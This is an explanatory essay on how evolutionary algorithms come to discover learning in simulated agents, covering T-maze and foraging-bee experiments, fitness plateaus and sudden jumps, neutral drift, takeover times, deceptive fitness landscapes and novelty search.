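# How evolution discovers learning: sudden fitness jumps, the Baldwin effect, and whether learning appears before it is optimised

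## What does it mean for evolution to discover learning?

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that looks for good designs by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. Since about 1990 researchers have used such programs to breed controllers for simulated animals and robots, and some have asked whether a population that begins with no ability to learn can evolve one. The question interests biologists because learning in nature must also have arisen among ancestors that lacked it, and engineers because the search might find learning systems that nobody knows how to design by hand.

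Two processes adapt an agent in these experiments. Selection works on a population over many generations, and learning works on one individual during its life. Floreano and Urzelai's *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents* describes evolution as a way of capturing fairly slow changes in the environment, which may span several generations. Learning can keep up with changes that happen while the agent is alive. Evolution operates on the genotype, the inherited description of an agent, while learning operates on the phenotype, the agent that develops from that description. In the usual (Darwinian) set-up, offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Some engineers instead write the learned changes back into the genotype, a scheme named after the naturalist Lamarck.

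### A small example: the T-maze

Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, evolved agents that navigate a T-shaped maze. On each trip, an agent starts at the foot of the T, turns left or right at the junction, collects the reward at the end of that arm and returns home. One arm holds a reward of 1.0 and the other a reward of 0.2. Each agent makes 100 trips in its life, and at some point around the middle the large reward moves to the other arm. Crashing subtracts 0.4 from the agent's score, and failing to get home subtracts 0.3. The total score is the agent's fitness, which determines which agents leave offspring.

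The genotype in this experiment is a table of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each possible connection in the agent's neural network, plus five more that govern how connections change. To build the phenotype, the program cubes each connection number, multiplies it by ten and discards any result below 0.1. A gene of 0.20 therefore gives 0.08, which means no connection. If a mutation (a random change to the genotype) raises that gene to 0.22, the result is 0.106 and a weak connection appears. Most mutations are small changes like this, but a few are large, and occasionally one inserts, duplicates or deletes a whole neuron.

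The program selects agents by dividing all 300 into groups of five and copying the best agent in each group over the other four. Each generation is one round of scoring, copying and mutating, and a run lasts 600 generations.

An agent that always goes left and always gets home finds the large reward on about half its trips and ends with about 60 points. If it always goes left but fails to get home, it ends with about 30. The best possible average is 98.8 rather than 100 because the agent has to find out where the reward is. It guesses wrong on its first trip half the time, which loses 0.4 points on average, and it must make one visit to the old location after the reward moves, which loses another 0.8.

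A fitness landscape is a picture of these scores as terrain. Each possible genotype is a point on the ground, its fitness is the height there, and neighbouring points are genotypes that differ by a small mutation. Agents that crash are on low ground, "always left" and "always right" are on hills with a height of about 60, and agents that track the reward are at about 98.8. The population tends to climb because the algorithm copies whatever scores higher. But it can climb only through genotypes that mutation has produced, so the height of a distant peak doesn't affect its direction.

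### How a network controls an agent, and how it can change

A neural network is a set of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each neuron holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects the next and in which direction. A neuron adds up the activations arriving from other neurons, each multiplied by its connection weight, and squashes the sum into a limited range:

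x_i = σ(Σ w_ji · x_j)

Here x_j is the activation of a sending neuron, w_ji is the weight from neuron j to neuron i, and σ is the squashing function.

The T-maze agent has inputs that signal a turning point, the end of the maze, home, and the size of the reward just collected. It has one output. A value below −1/3 makes the agent turn left, a value above 1/3 makes it turn right, and anything in between sends it straight on. Suppose the only connection runs from the turning-point input to the output, with a weight of 2. In a corridor the input is 0, the output is 0 and the agent walks straight. At the junction the input is 1, the output comes to about 0.76 and the agent turns right. Change the weight to −2 and it turns left. That is inborn behaviour in its simplest form: one inherited number settles which way the agent goes, whatever it found there last time. (It would still do badly, since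 the way home calls for the opposite turn.)

A plasticity rule is a formula that changes the weights while the agent is alive. Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017), in *Born to Learn*, a review of evolved networks of this kind, give the general form:

Δw = f(x, θ)

Δw is the change in a weight. The vector x holds signals available at the connection, such as the activations of the two neurons it joins and the current weight, and sometimes an error signal or a signal from elsewhere in the network. The vector θ holds fixed parameters that evolution can search. The simplest case is the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb:

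Δw = η · x_j · x_i

The learning rate η scales each weight change. With η at 0.1 and activations of 0.8 and 0.5, the weight increases by 0.04. If the activations have opposite signs, it decreases. The T-maze experiment used a more flexible rule, Δw = η · (A·x_j·x_i + B·x_j + C·x_i + D), in which evolution set all five parameters. It also allowed neuromodulation, in which signals from some neurons increase, reduce or switch off these weight changes in others.

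An agent inherits its starting weights and the parameters of its learning rule, and its later weights depend on what happens to it.

### Fixed weights, tuned learning and learning from scratch

In the oldest type of experiment, evolution replaces training. It sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed for life.

Another type starts with a learning method the designer already trusts and lets evolution adjust it. The textbook chapter *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, which Sebastian Risi co-wrote, describes a 2006 example called NEAT+Q. Each agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring and corrects the estimate after every step. Evolution chooses the wiring and starting weights of the network that makes those estimates. The population may get much better at learning, but it had the learning method from the first generation.

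In the third type, the first generation cannot learn. The T-maze runs that allowed weight changes are an example. They began with very small networks and random connections, and no agent had wiring that would let a reward improve its choice on the next trip.

Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi treat the last two cases as different aims. One is to bootstrap learning in a system with no learning capabilities, and the other is to optimise a system that already has them. Discovery of learning, then, is the first appearance of a heritable learning mechanism in a population, and optimisation is the improvement of that mechanism by later selection. A single run can contain both. The claim that discovery regularly comes first, producing a weak mechanism that selection then refines, is empirical and needs its own evidence.

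The review rightly treats the distinction as a matter of degree, because "from scratch" nearly always overstates what evolution had to find. In the T-maze, the designers supplied the plasticity formula, a reward input and neurons able to switch plasticity on and off, and evolution had to find a working arrangement of these parts. More was supplied in a 1996 robot experiment by Floreano and Mondada, which the textbook chapter also describes. The genotype specified one of four Hebbian-type rules and one of four learning rates for each connection, while the weights themselves started at small random values. The best robots were moving along without getting stuck at walls in fewer than ten cycles of sensing and moving. Evolution discovered a combination of rules that produced this learning, but the rules it selected from were already learning rules.

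In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) object to postulating learning rules and then evolving their parameters. They recommend setting a task that requires changes in behaviour, evolving networks with no explicit learning mechanism, and only then examining how the successful ones do it. An awkward consequence is that one can no longer identify a learner by checking whether its weights change.

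### Telling a learner from an agent that merely reacts

Machine learning researchers usually say a program learns if its performance on some class of tasks improves with experience. A purely reactive agent chooses its action from its present inputs alone. The T-maze distinguishes learning agents from reactive ones. At the junction, the agent's inputs are practically the same on every trip, so if it turns left early in life and turns right once the reward has moved, the difference must come from something it has kept from earlier trips.

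To count as learning, an agent's choices have to depend on past reward. Dependence on the past alone is too weak a criterion, since an agent that alternated left and right would meet it. Soltoggio, Dürr and colleagues (2007), in *Evolving Neuromodulatory Topologies for Reinforcement Learning-like Problems*, tested for dependence on reward with simulated bees that collect nectar from blue and yellow flowers. Partway through each stretch of a bee's life, the experimenters swapped the colours, so that the richer flower became the poorer one. An evolved bee took a few flights to change its preference and then settled on the richer colour. In the hardest stretch, where even the better flower was sometimes empty, the bee tolerated occasional empty visits. After three in a row it left the better flower, then came straight back.

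An agent's score alone does not always show whether it can learn. Phattanasri and colleagues analysed the possible strategies for a task in which an agent smells one of two foods and must open or close its mouth, while the environment determines which food is edible. On random sequences, an agent that always opens its mouth or always eats the same food scores 50%. A crude learner that ignores the smell, repeating its last action if it was rewarded and switching if not, also scores 50%. Only an agent that links smell, action and reward can reach 100%. If the trials are badly mixed, non-learners can score above 50%.

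Interventions give better evidence. If an agent learns from reward, cutting off the reward signal should leave it unable to find the better option. The wiring of the evolved bees is consistent with this, since all 225 successful networks that the bee team examined used the reward input. However, this test detects only learning from reward. The textbook chapter describes simulated four-legged robots, evolved by Najarro and Risi, that received no reward signal during their lives. Their weights started at random, and Hebbian rules driven only by the activity in the network had them walking well within 30 to 80 time steps, even with leg damage that they had never encountered during evolution.

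The other intervention targets the weight changes. Soltoggio and colleagues took successful T-maze agents that had evolved with neuromodulation and disabled their modulatory neurons. This left ordinary plastic networks, whose weights kept changing with no signal to turn the changes up, down or off. The agents still walked straight down corridors and turned at junctions without extra crashes, but none of them could learn where the large reward was. This is good evidence that their learning depended on control over the weight changes. The removal was not perfectly clean, because most of the agents could now turn in only one direction and so could no longer get home.

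Freezing all the weights would be a harsher test, but some networks can learn even then. A recurrent network, one whose connections form loops, can hold a memory by carrying activity forward from one moment to the next. Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and without Adaptive Synapses*, placed simulated robots among items that were either all food or all poison, where a robot could find out only by eating one. Recurrent networks with fixed weights solved the task in all five runs, and networks with plastic weights in three of five. In a typical fixed-weight solution, a strong connection from the left-turn output back to itself kept the robot foraging until a pain signal broke the loop, after which the robot drove to a wall and avoided the poison. Phattanasri and colleagues got a three-neuron network with fixed weights to score 99.97% on the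 food task. Its activity drifted towards one of two stable patterns depending on which food was currently edible, and this served as its memory.

The bee experiment also shows that changing weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. Two of the 20 runs with fixed weights each produced a poor learner, and no bee learned in the 20 control runs with plasticity switched on permanently. The behavioural test therefore has to come first, and freezing the weights then helps to show where the learning happens.

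Phattanasri and colleagues doubt that even behaviour gives a sharp boundary. Some of their group's earlier walking robots took several steps to settle into a rhythm, improving with each step because of feedback from the legs, and it is unclear whether that counts as learning. They suggest that learning may not be a natural category, and that agents may change on a continuum of timescales. If they are right, the generation in which a population "discovers" learning depends partly on what the experimenter counts as learning. This is a real difficulty for gradual cases, but a much smaller one for tasks like the T-maze, where tracking the reward is worth almost 40 points more than ignoring it.

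### Constant and changeable facts

That gap exists only because the reward moves. If the reward had stayed in the left arm in every generation, an agent born to turn left would collect all 100 points, while one that began by guessing and then learned would average 99.6. Selection would not favour the learner, except perhaps as a route to the inborn behaviour (the Baldwin effect). Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi distinguish constant facts, which evolution can encode in the genotype, from changeable ones, such as the present location of food, which it cannot.

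Changeable facts also help the experimenter, because they limit the fitness that inborn behaviour can reach. Over a lifetime, the average flower in the bees' field yields about 190 microlitres of nectar, and the better flower about 270. A bee born with a fixed preference for blue or yellow stays near 190, so when a population's fitness climbs well past that, some bee has begun to use what it found on earlier flights.

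## What happens when learning first appears in an evolving population?

It is easier to see learning appear in the simulated bees than in most experiments, because learners collect more nectar than non-learners by a known amount. Soltoggio and colleagues evolved the bees in 50 separate runs of 4,000 generations each, and learning appeared in 45. The fitness curve that their 2007 paper gives as a typical example stays near 190 microlitres for a long time and then rises steeply. They report that the jump came early in some runs and late in others. The long wait and the fast rise have different causes, and neither cause is specific to learning.

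### A life of 300 flights

Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) had already evolved bees of this kind in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, starting from a hand-built model of bumblebee foraging. Soltoggio and colleagues kept the bee and its field but let evolution design the network.

Blue and yellow patches, each a metre square, cover a field 60 metres on a side. Everything else, including the sky, is grey. Each flight starts 8 to 9 metres up, and the bee descends at half a metre per second, looking through a single eye with a narrow cone of view. Its network receives the percentages of blue, yellow and grey in that cone. Every second the bee either keeps its heading or takes a new one at random, and the chance of a new heading is

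P = 1 / (1 + exp(m·a + b))

Here a is the activation of the output neuron, and m and b are inherited numbers. In one successful bee, m was 42.47 and b was 4.75. With those values, the bee turns away 98% of the time when the activation is −0.2 and less than 1% of the time when it is 0. A bee therefore prefers blue if a view full of yellow pushes its output below zero.

When the bee lands, it gets whatever nectar the flower holds, and a reward input gives the amount for that one second. The reward input is zero during flight. A separate input signals the landing.

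A life lasts 300 flights and passes through three scenarios, which differ in how the two flowers pay.

| Scenario | Better flower | Poorer flower | 100 flights, choosing blindly | 100 flights, always the better flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 µl every time | 0.3 µl every time | 55 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.7 µl every time | 1.0 µl on one visit in five, otherwise nothing | 45 | 70 |
| 3 | 1.6 µl on three visits in four, otherwise nothing | 0.8 µl on three visits in four, otherwise nothing | 90 | 120 |
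| Whole life | | | 190 | 270 |

With these reward amounts, some simple rules fail in at least one scenario. A bee that always stuck with a flower paying 0.8 would do well in scenario 1 but badly in scenario 3, where the poorer flower pays 0.8. A bee that chased the largest single reward would choose badly in scenario 2.

The colour that starts out better is random. The colours swap about halfway through each scenario, give or take up to 15 flights, and swap again with probability one half whenever the scenario changes. An inherited timetable such as "blue first, then yellow" is therefore right only half the time. A bee that follows one averages at most 190, and reaches that only if it never lands on the grey ground, which gives no reward.

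Now suppose a bee always lands on flowers and picks the better one on a fraction p of its flights. Always choosing the poorer flower would bring 30 + 20 + 60 = 110, and always choosing the better one 270, so

fitness = 110 + 160p

A blind bee has p = 0.5 and earns 190, while a weak learner with p = 0.6 earns 206. No bee reaches the maximum of 270 in practice, because a learner loses some nectar while finding the better flower, just as learners in the T-maze lost some reward while finding where it was. For scenario 1 alone, Soltoggio's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary and Computational Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity* (2008), puts this loss at 0.75, which leaves 79.25 out of 80. The loss is greater in the scenarios with random rewards, since one empty flower is only weak evidence of which flower is better.

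These figures vary with luck. From the reward table, the lifetime total of a bee that picks colours at random has a standard deviation of about 7.7 microlitres. The luckiest of a hundred such bees will typically score about 209, which is more than the feeble learner earns on average, so a single high score is not evidence of learning. Unlike luck, though, a learning mechanism passes to offspring.

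### What the runs found

Each run held a population of 100 bees. In every generation the program kept the 50 that had gathered the most nectar, bred the next 100 from them and carried the best one over unchanged. The genotype was a string of letters in which certain sequences marked a neuron, and the stretches that followed served as the neuron's input and output tags. The program set the connection between two neurons by comparing the output tag of one with the input tag of the other. A closer match gave a stronger connection, and a match below a threshold gave none. Each bee also inherited m, b and the five numbers of its plasticity rule.

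Soltoggio and colleagues tested one evolved bee from the 45 successful runs in a fourth scenario that none of its ancestors had met. Both flowers gave the same reward, but one was empty on a quarter of visits and the other on three quarters. The bee settled on the more reliable flower, whether the reward was 0.8 or 0.3. It also adapted faster to a swap of colours than to a change of scenario, which makes sense because a new scenario changes what counts as a disappointing visit.

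Of the 40 control runs without working neuromodulation, 20 had fixed weights and 20 had permanent plasticity. They produced only the two poor fixed-weight learners, which learned only in the easier scenarios, 1 or 2. According to the table, a bee that learns in just one of those two scenarios and chooses blindly elsewhere can earn at most 215.

Learning on this task does not require neuromodulation, even though evolution found a learner in 45 of 50 runs with it and only two of 40 without it. Soltoggio's thesis describes further experiments in which networks without neuromodulation solved all four scenarios of the same bee task in most of 30 runs. Many of these networks consisted of a single output neuron with plastic connections. The runs used a different genetic encoding, a larger population of 150 and a simpler rule for turning, and no experiment shows which of these changes mattered. The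 2007 controls show only that, with their encoding and 4,000 generations, evolution rarely found a learner unless it could switch plasticity on and off. How long a population takes to evolve learning depends on the whole search, including how genes become networks, as much as on the task.

### Why the population waits

Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi reproduce the 2007 curve in their review and put the discovery of learning at about generation 1,000. Fitness therefore did not improve during the first quarter of the run.

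The populations took time to find a set of connections and rule parameters that worked together, but they had enough neurons from the start. Each bee in the first generation had two ordinary and two modulatory neurons, while the successful networks at the end averaged 1.13 ordinary and 1.11 modulatory ones.

Half of such an arrangement usually doesn't raise a bee's score. If a bee has a connection from the reward input to its output neuron but no plasticity, the reward arrives in the landing second, after the bee has chosen a flower, and the input is back at zero by the next flight. Unless some loop in the network keeps a trace of the reward, the connection cannot affect the next choice, and the bee still scores 190, as it did without the connection. If a bee's weights instead change at every landing but the reward has no influence on the change, the bee will drift towards one colour or the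 other for reasons unrelated to nectar, or its weights may drift so far that it starts landing on grey. It scores 190 or less. A bee scores more only if it has both halves and their signs are right.

So fitness does not rise gradually on the way to learning, and selection cannot guide the population towards it. During the wait, selection only removes bees that have lost the ability to land on flowers. Among the bees that can land, the genes keep changing at random. The letter encoding allows many changes that leave the network as it was, because two tags that fail to match can mutate in many ways and still fail to match. This random change in genes that makes no difference to fitness is called neutral drift. It keeps moving the population to new combinations of genes, some of which are one mutation away from learning.

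If each newborn bee has the same small chance u of being the first learner, a population of 100 has a chance of about 100u of producing one in each generation, and the average wait is 1/(100u) generations. An average wait of 1,000 generations therefore means one learner in every 100,000 births. Waits vary widely because the chance doesn't grow with time, so a population that has waited 900 generations is no closer to a learner than one that has waited ten. The results roughly fit a constant chance. Five of the 50 runs had still found nothing after 4,000 generations, as expected if the average wait were about 1,700 generations. With that average, half of the runs would jump before generation 1,200, and about one in 18 before generation 100. Soltoggio and colleagues don't list the dates of the jumps, so nobody can check these predictions against their data. A constant chance is also too simple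 an assumption, since drift may carry a population into regions where learners are easier or harder to reach.

An earlier simulation of bees by Niv and colleagues shows directly that an incomplete learner can be useless. Each bee had 28 genes and a network whose possible connections the designers had laid out in advance. Niv and colleagues ran ten populations of 100 bees for 500 generations, and five evolved learning. In each of those five, the decisive step was the almost simultaneous arrival of eight genes, which set the structure of the network and made the weights attached to colour change only when a reward arrived. Bees missing just one or two of these genes were no use.

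### Why the rise is quick

Once a learner appears, its kind can take over the population in as few as seven generations. The program keeps the best 50 of 100 bees and breeds them back to 100, so each survivor leaves two offspring on average. A learner that is certain to be among the best 50 can therefore at most double its kind each generation, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and then all 100. Researchers call the time this takes the takeover time, which Rudolph defines as the expected number of rounds of selection until a population that starts with one copy of its best member consists entirely of copies of it. The idea goes back to Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, which compares common ways of selecting parents.

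The first learner does not have to be very good to spread. A bee with p = 0.6 gains on average 16 microlitres more than a blind one, about twice the standard deviation due to luck, so it lands in the upper half of a blind population roughly 98% of the time, and its type nearly doubles each generation. A bee with p = 0.52 gains only 3 microlitres more, but it still gets into the upper half about two times in three. Its type grows by a factor of 1.3 each generation and spreads through the population in about 17 generations, if it survives the first few.

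Learning may disappear soon after it first appears. A new type starts as a single animal, and one unlucky life or one damaging mutation in its offspring can end it. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, a mathematical study of evolutionary algorithms, finds that a fitter newcomer either spreads, and the population settles at a higher fitness level, or vanishes, leaving only an isolated spike in the record of the best fitness. Soltoggio and colleagues copied the best simulated bee unchanged into the next generation, which gives a new learner some protection, but only in generations when it has the top score.

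Mating can also break up a newly found combination of genes. Niv and colleagues crossed the genes of two parents with an exchange probability of 0.25. Suppose this means each gene had that chance of coming from the other parent, and a bee with all eight crucial genes mates with one that differs from it in four. On average, the pair produces only 0.32 offspring that still have the full set. In that experiment a perfect forager could expect to become a parent at most about 1.6 times as often as an average one, so its line would shrink by half each generation. A lone learner could found a growing line only if the rest of the population had already drifted to within a gene or so of it. This rough calculation may help explain why half of those runs failed, and why the eight genes appeared to arrive together in the runs that succeeded.

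After the takeover, every bee has a mechanism that responds to reward, so small changes to its learning rate or starting weights now make it a little better or worse. By the formula, a mutation that raises p by 0.05 adds 8 microlitres, about one standard deviation, and a bee that has it gets into the upper half about 84% of the time. The three scenarios also provide intermediate rewards, since a bee that has mastered one can gain another 25 or 30 microlitres by mastering the next. Improvements that selection could not have used before the jump now spread one after another. Consistent with this, Soltoggio and colleagues report that fitness rises relatively quickly once a run has found a strategy.

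The scale of the graph makes the jump look more sudden than it is. On a plot ten centimetres wide that covers 4,000 generations, seven generations take up less than a fifth of a millimetre, so a takeover by steady doubling looks like a vertical line.

### Steps without learning

Only the list of parts in this explanation is specific to learning. A long search with no fitness gradient, followed by fast spread, should happen whenever an improvement needs several things at once, and it does. The successful runs of Niv and colleagues contain two fitness jumps, and only the second comes from learning. The first came when the bees evolved a negative connection from the input for neutral (grey) ground, which made them turn away instead of landing on it. This rule is inborn and works the same in every life. The five failed runs also made the first jump but never made the second.

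Some of the best theoretical work on such jumps concerns systems with no behaviour. In *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999) describe epochal evolution, in which sudden innovations interrupt long periods of unchanging average fitness. Their example uses strings of 30 binary digits, divided into three blocks of ten. A string earns one point for each block that exactly matches a set pattern, so a block with nine correct digits earns nothing. Of the roughly one billion possible strings, 3.14 million score 1, 3,069 score 2, and one scores 3.

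The population consisted of 250 such strings, initially random, and each digit had a 0.5% chance of mutating per generation. At first every string scored 0. Around generation 20 a string with one complete block appeared, and its descendants quickly took over. Another step followed around generation 60, and the perfect string appeared around generation 170. Between steps the scores stayed flat while digits in the unfinished blocks kept changing at random, because those changes didn't affect a string's score until they completed a block.

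Crutchfield and van Nimwegen therefore picture a population that has stopped improving as wandering through a large region of genotypes with equal fitness until it finds one of the few exits ("portals") to a region of higher fitness. Its fitness stays level for a long time because the region is large and the exits are rare. In the usual fitness landscape, by contrast, such a population is stuck on a hilltop and has to cross a valley to improve. In the bees, the level region would be the many networks that land on flowers and choose blindly, and the exits would be the networks one mutation short of learning.

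A population can be stuck because every path to a better genotype passes through worse ones, or because exits from a level region are rare, and the difference affects how long it stays stuck. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999) call the first a fitness barrier and the second an entropy barrier, and compare them mathematically in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*. In their model, one genotype has a raised fitness, a better one lies a set number of mutations away, and everything in between is worse by an adjustable amount. The time to cross grows roughly exponentially with the number of mutations needed and depends only weakly on how bad the intermediate genotypes are. Escape is faster by orders of magnitude when the intermediates are no worse than the starting point.

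For example, suppose an escape takes two mutations. If the first is harmless, its carriers can persist for many generations and sometimes become common, and each of their offspring is another chance for the second mutation. If the first does real damage, its carriers soon disappear, and the second mutation has to occur in one of the few offspring they leave. Whether the damage is moderate or severe matters little, because the carriers have few descendants either way. They therefore expect a population to escape along a level path if there is one, and otherwise across the narrowest valley, even if it is deep.

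The bees probably faced both kinds of barrier. A reward connection without plasticity is harmless, so bees can carry it indefinitely. Uncontrolled plasticity may well be harmful, and none of the 20 control runs in which plasticity was always on produced learners. No one has mapped the genotypes around a first learner in this experiment to find out which route its ancestors took. The theory favours the harmless route, but it assumes that each genotype has a fixed score and that there is no mating, whereas the bees mated and their scores were noisy. The noise may have helped, because a mutation that lowers the score by a microlitre or two is hard to distinguish from bad luck and so drifts almost as freely as a neutral one. In other tasks, an incomplete learner scores clearly worse than a good non-learner, which is the problem of deception.

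Plateaus and steps in fitness also occur outside artificial bees. *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks*, a theoretical study of populations in which every mutation is either neutral or strongly harmful, lists earlier reports of them from the fossil record, evolving bacteria, models of RNA molecules and self-copying computer programs. It also explains how average fitness can rise in a step even when no better genotype exists. This happens when the population drifts into a region where fewer mutations are harmful, so fewer offspring are born damaged. A step in average fitness therefore doesn't prove that a new ability has evolved, and it is wise to check that the best fitness has risen as well.

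Many things besides learning can therefore arrive in a jump, so a jump alone is weak evidence of learning. Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi call such jumps common when evolution discovers learning from scratch, and trace them to a 1991 experiment by Fontanari and Meir. That description is fair, but the curve's shape doesn't show whether the population had learned to track rewards or merely to avoid bare ground. In the 2007 experiment, the evidence of learning is the height of the curve, which settles well above the 190 line.

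Whether fitness jumps also depends on the task. If an environment rewarded each part of a learning mechanism separately, selection could favour each part as it arose, and learning could evolve gradually.

### One run or the average of fifty

Whether a reader sees a jump also depends on how experimenters plot their results. They usually average many runs, which hides jumps that happen at different times.

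Suppose each of the 50 bee populations stays at 190 until it discovers learning and then jumps at once to 260, and suppose the wait averages 1,700 generations, as estimated above. After 500 generations about a quarter of the runs have jumped, and the average over all runs is about 208. It reaches about 221 after 1,000 generations, 238 after 2,000 and 253 after 4,000. The average rises smoothly and gradually levels off, as if the populations improved a little at a time, although each one improves in a single jump.

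One reason Soltoggio's thesis gives for plotting medians in the later experiments is that solutions cluster around certain fitness values, so an average may describe none of them. The median (the score of the middle run when the runs are put in order) does better, but it can also mislead. In the same imaginary set of runs, it stays at 190 until half the runs have jumped, at about generation 1,200, and then rises to 260. The jump is real, but its timing is that of the middle run, and the curve shows neither the early discoveries nor the runs that never succeeded.

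A graph of a single run shows the jump as it happened, but somebody had to choose the run. The 2007 paper prints one it calls typical. In the thesis, the caption to the same graph says that a jump was visible in all such curves, but readers have to take this on trust for the other runs. It would be better to draw all 50 curves faintly on one graph, or to shift them sideways so that every discovery falls at the same point and then average them. The average would show how steep the rise is and how far the first step goes.

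The height of that first step helps show whether evolution first finds a weak form of learning and only later improves it. If the population's fitness rises from 190 to 206 and then climbs further, the first learner was weak, but if it reaches 250 within a few generations, a single mutation may have produced a nearly optimised learner. Learners take over the population in about seven generations and improvements follow soon after, so a curve spanning 4,000 generations cannot distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them would require saving the first learners from the generation in which they appeared and testing them on their own.

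## Why is learning hard for selection to find?

Most half-built learning mechanisms lower the simulated bees' fitness only slightly, so the parts could come together by chance. In other tasks, a half-built mechanism lowers fitness enough that selection removes it before a mutation completes it. Researchers call such tasks deceptive. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2012) repeats an intuitive definition from Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, in which a deceptive objective misleads a search "by actively pointing the wrong way". Their standard example is a robot in a maze, scored by how close it ends up to the goal. A robot that ends up in a dead end beside the goal scores well. The correct route leads away from the goal at first, so selection discards the robots that start along it.

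Learning has dead ends of this kind too, and a maze with a single junction is enough to show them.

### Six agents in a T-maze

Suppose an agent makes 100 trips in the two-armed maze, again with a reward of 1.0 in one arm and 0.2 in the other. The large reward starts in either arm with equal chance and moves to the other about halfway through, at a moment that varies from life to life. Suppose also that every agent gets home safely. A good learner can follow a simple rule: return to the same arm after a large reward, and change arms after a small one. To do this, it must know which arm it last visited and what it found there.

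| Rule | What the agent must remember | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | Nothing | 60 |
| Turn at random | Nothing | 60 |
| Change arms on every trip | Last turn | 60 |
| Turn left after a large reward, otherwise right | Last reward | 50 |
| Change arms after a large reward, stay after a small one | Both | 21.2 |
| Stay after a large reward, change arms after a small one | Both | 98.8 |

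The first three agents average 0.6 a trip. The fourth reacts to reward but doesn't remember where it found it. A large reward sends it left and a small one sends it right. While the large reward is on the right, the agent therefore alternates between the arms. While the large reward is on the left, it stays in whichever arm it is in, collecting either 1.0 on every trip or 0.2 on every trip. It starts on the right because it has found nothing before its first trip. Averaged over many lives, it scores 50, ten points less than the agent that ignores reward.

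The fifth agent has a complete learning mechanism that works backwards, so it reliably finds the small reward and stays there. In a network with a plasticity rule, one mutation that reverses the sign of the learning rate η could make it the best agent in the table. But because it has the lowest score, selection would almost certainly remove it first.

A real network also risks crashing the agent when it switches arms. To switch, a plastic network has to move its output from one side of the dead zone between −1/3 and 1/3 to the other, and if the output stops inside the zone, the agent hits the wall at the junction. A crash forfeits the reward for that trip and subtracts another 0.4. Suppose an agent has learned a little and picks the better arm on 55% of its safe trips, but crashes on one trip in 20. Over 100 trips it scores 95 × 0.64 − 5 × 0.4 = 58.8, which is still less than "always left"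 scores. If it crashes on one trip in ten, it has to pick the better arm on 64% of its safe trips just to match "always left".

Early in a run, a fixed habit is easier to evolve than learning because a single connection produces it, and it has higher fitness than a clumsy learner. Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010), in *Evolving plastic neural networks with novelty search*, describe this as the main obstacle, since fitness is easier to improve at first without learning and evolution therefore tends to exploit static rules that suit the particular task.

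A T-maze is more deceptive the better a fixed habit can score in it. If the large reward were in the left arm on 90% of trips, always going left would score 92, and a new learner would have to be nearly perfect to beat it. Deception delays learning but doesn't always prevent it. In 2008, for example, Soltoggio and colleagues evolved successful T-maze learners by selecting on score alone.

### Selecting for new behaviour

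One remedy is to stop selecting for the score. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed novelty search, in which the program breeds from agents that behave differently from those it has already seen. The experimenter chooses how to describe an agent's behaviour and how to measure the distance between two descriptions. The program then compares each agent with the current population and with an archive of earlier novel agents. The usual measure is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours on record:

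novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, y_i)

Here x is the agent's behaviour and y_1 to y_k are its nearest neighbours. The experimenter still checks the score, but only to see when a good agent has appeared.

An invented example shows how this could lead to learning. Suppose each agent lives two lives of ten trips, with the large reward on the left in one life and on the right in the other. The distance between two agents is the number of the 20 turns on which they differ. In a population of "always left" agents, another "always left" agent has a novelty of 0. A good learner that starts each life by turning left differs from the others on nine turns. The backwards learner also differs on nine, so it has the same novelty even though it scores very badly.

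An agent that ignores reward and has no randomness behaves identically in both lives, so it can produce only 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible descriptions. Once the population has tried the easily reached descriptions among those 1,024, most of the unfamiliar ones left are those in which the two lives differ. An agent without randomness can produce these only if reward affects where it goes. Lehman and Stanley also note that very many genotypes produce the same behaviour, which makes searching through behaviours more manageable than the number of genotypes suggests.

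In *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009) tested the idea in a T-maze whose deceptiveness they could adjust. Novelty search did significantly better than selection by fitness, which they attribute to novelty search encouraging adaptive behaviour. Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010) extended the comparison to several tasks with changing rewards. They traced the difference to intermediate behaviours that novelty search found and fitness search missed.

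Is learning unusually hard for selection to find? In *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014) adapted the T-maze in three ways, so that agents had to communicate, remember or learn. The program reset each network's activity before every trip, so agents could not use recurrent activity to carry information from one trip to the next.

- In the communication task, an agent could send a signal at the end of one trip and receive it at the start of the next.
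- In the memory task, the agent saw A or B and then X or Y before setting off. A followed by X meant that the reward was on the left, and the other three pairs meant that it was on the right.
- In the learning task, neuromodulated plasticity could change the connection weights after each trip.

Selection by fitness mostly produced agents that always turned the same way, and it succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts. That habit can score well. In the memory task, if the four pairs came up equally often, an agent that always turned right would be correct three times in four without remembering anything. Novelty search succeeded in about 79% of attempts at communication, 81% at memory and 57% at learning. Learning benefited least, possibly because an unused signal does no harm, whereas weights that change at the wrong time also spoil behaviour that already worked.

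The successful agents' line of descent under novelty search included many drops in fitness, which supports the deception explanation. One useful ancestor of a communicating agent went to the opposite corridor for some inputs, which lowered its score much as backwards learning does in the table above.

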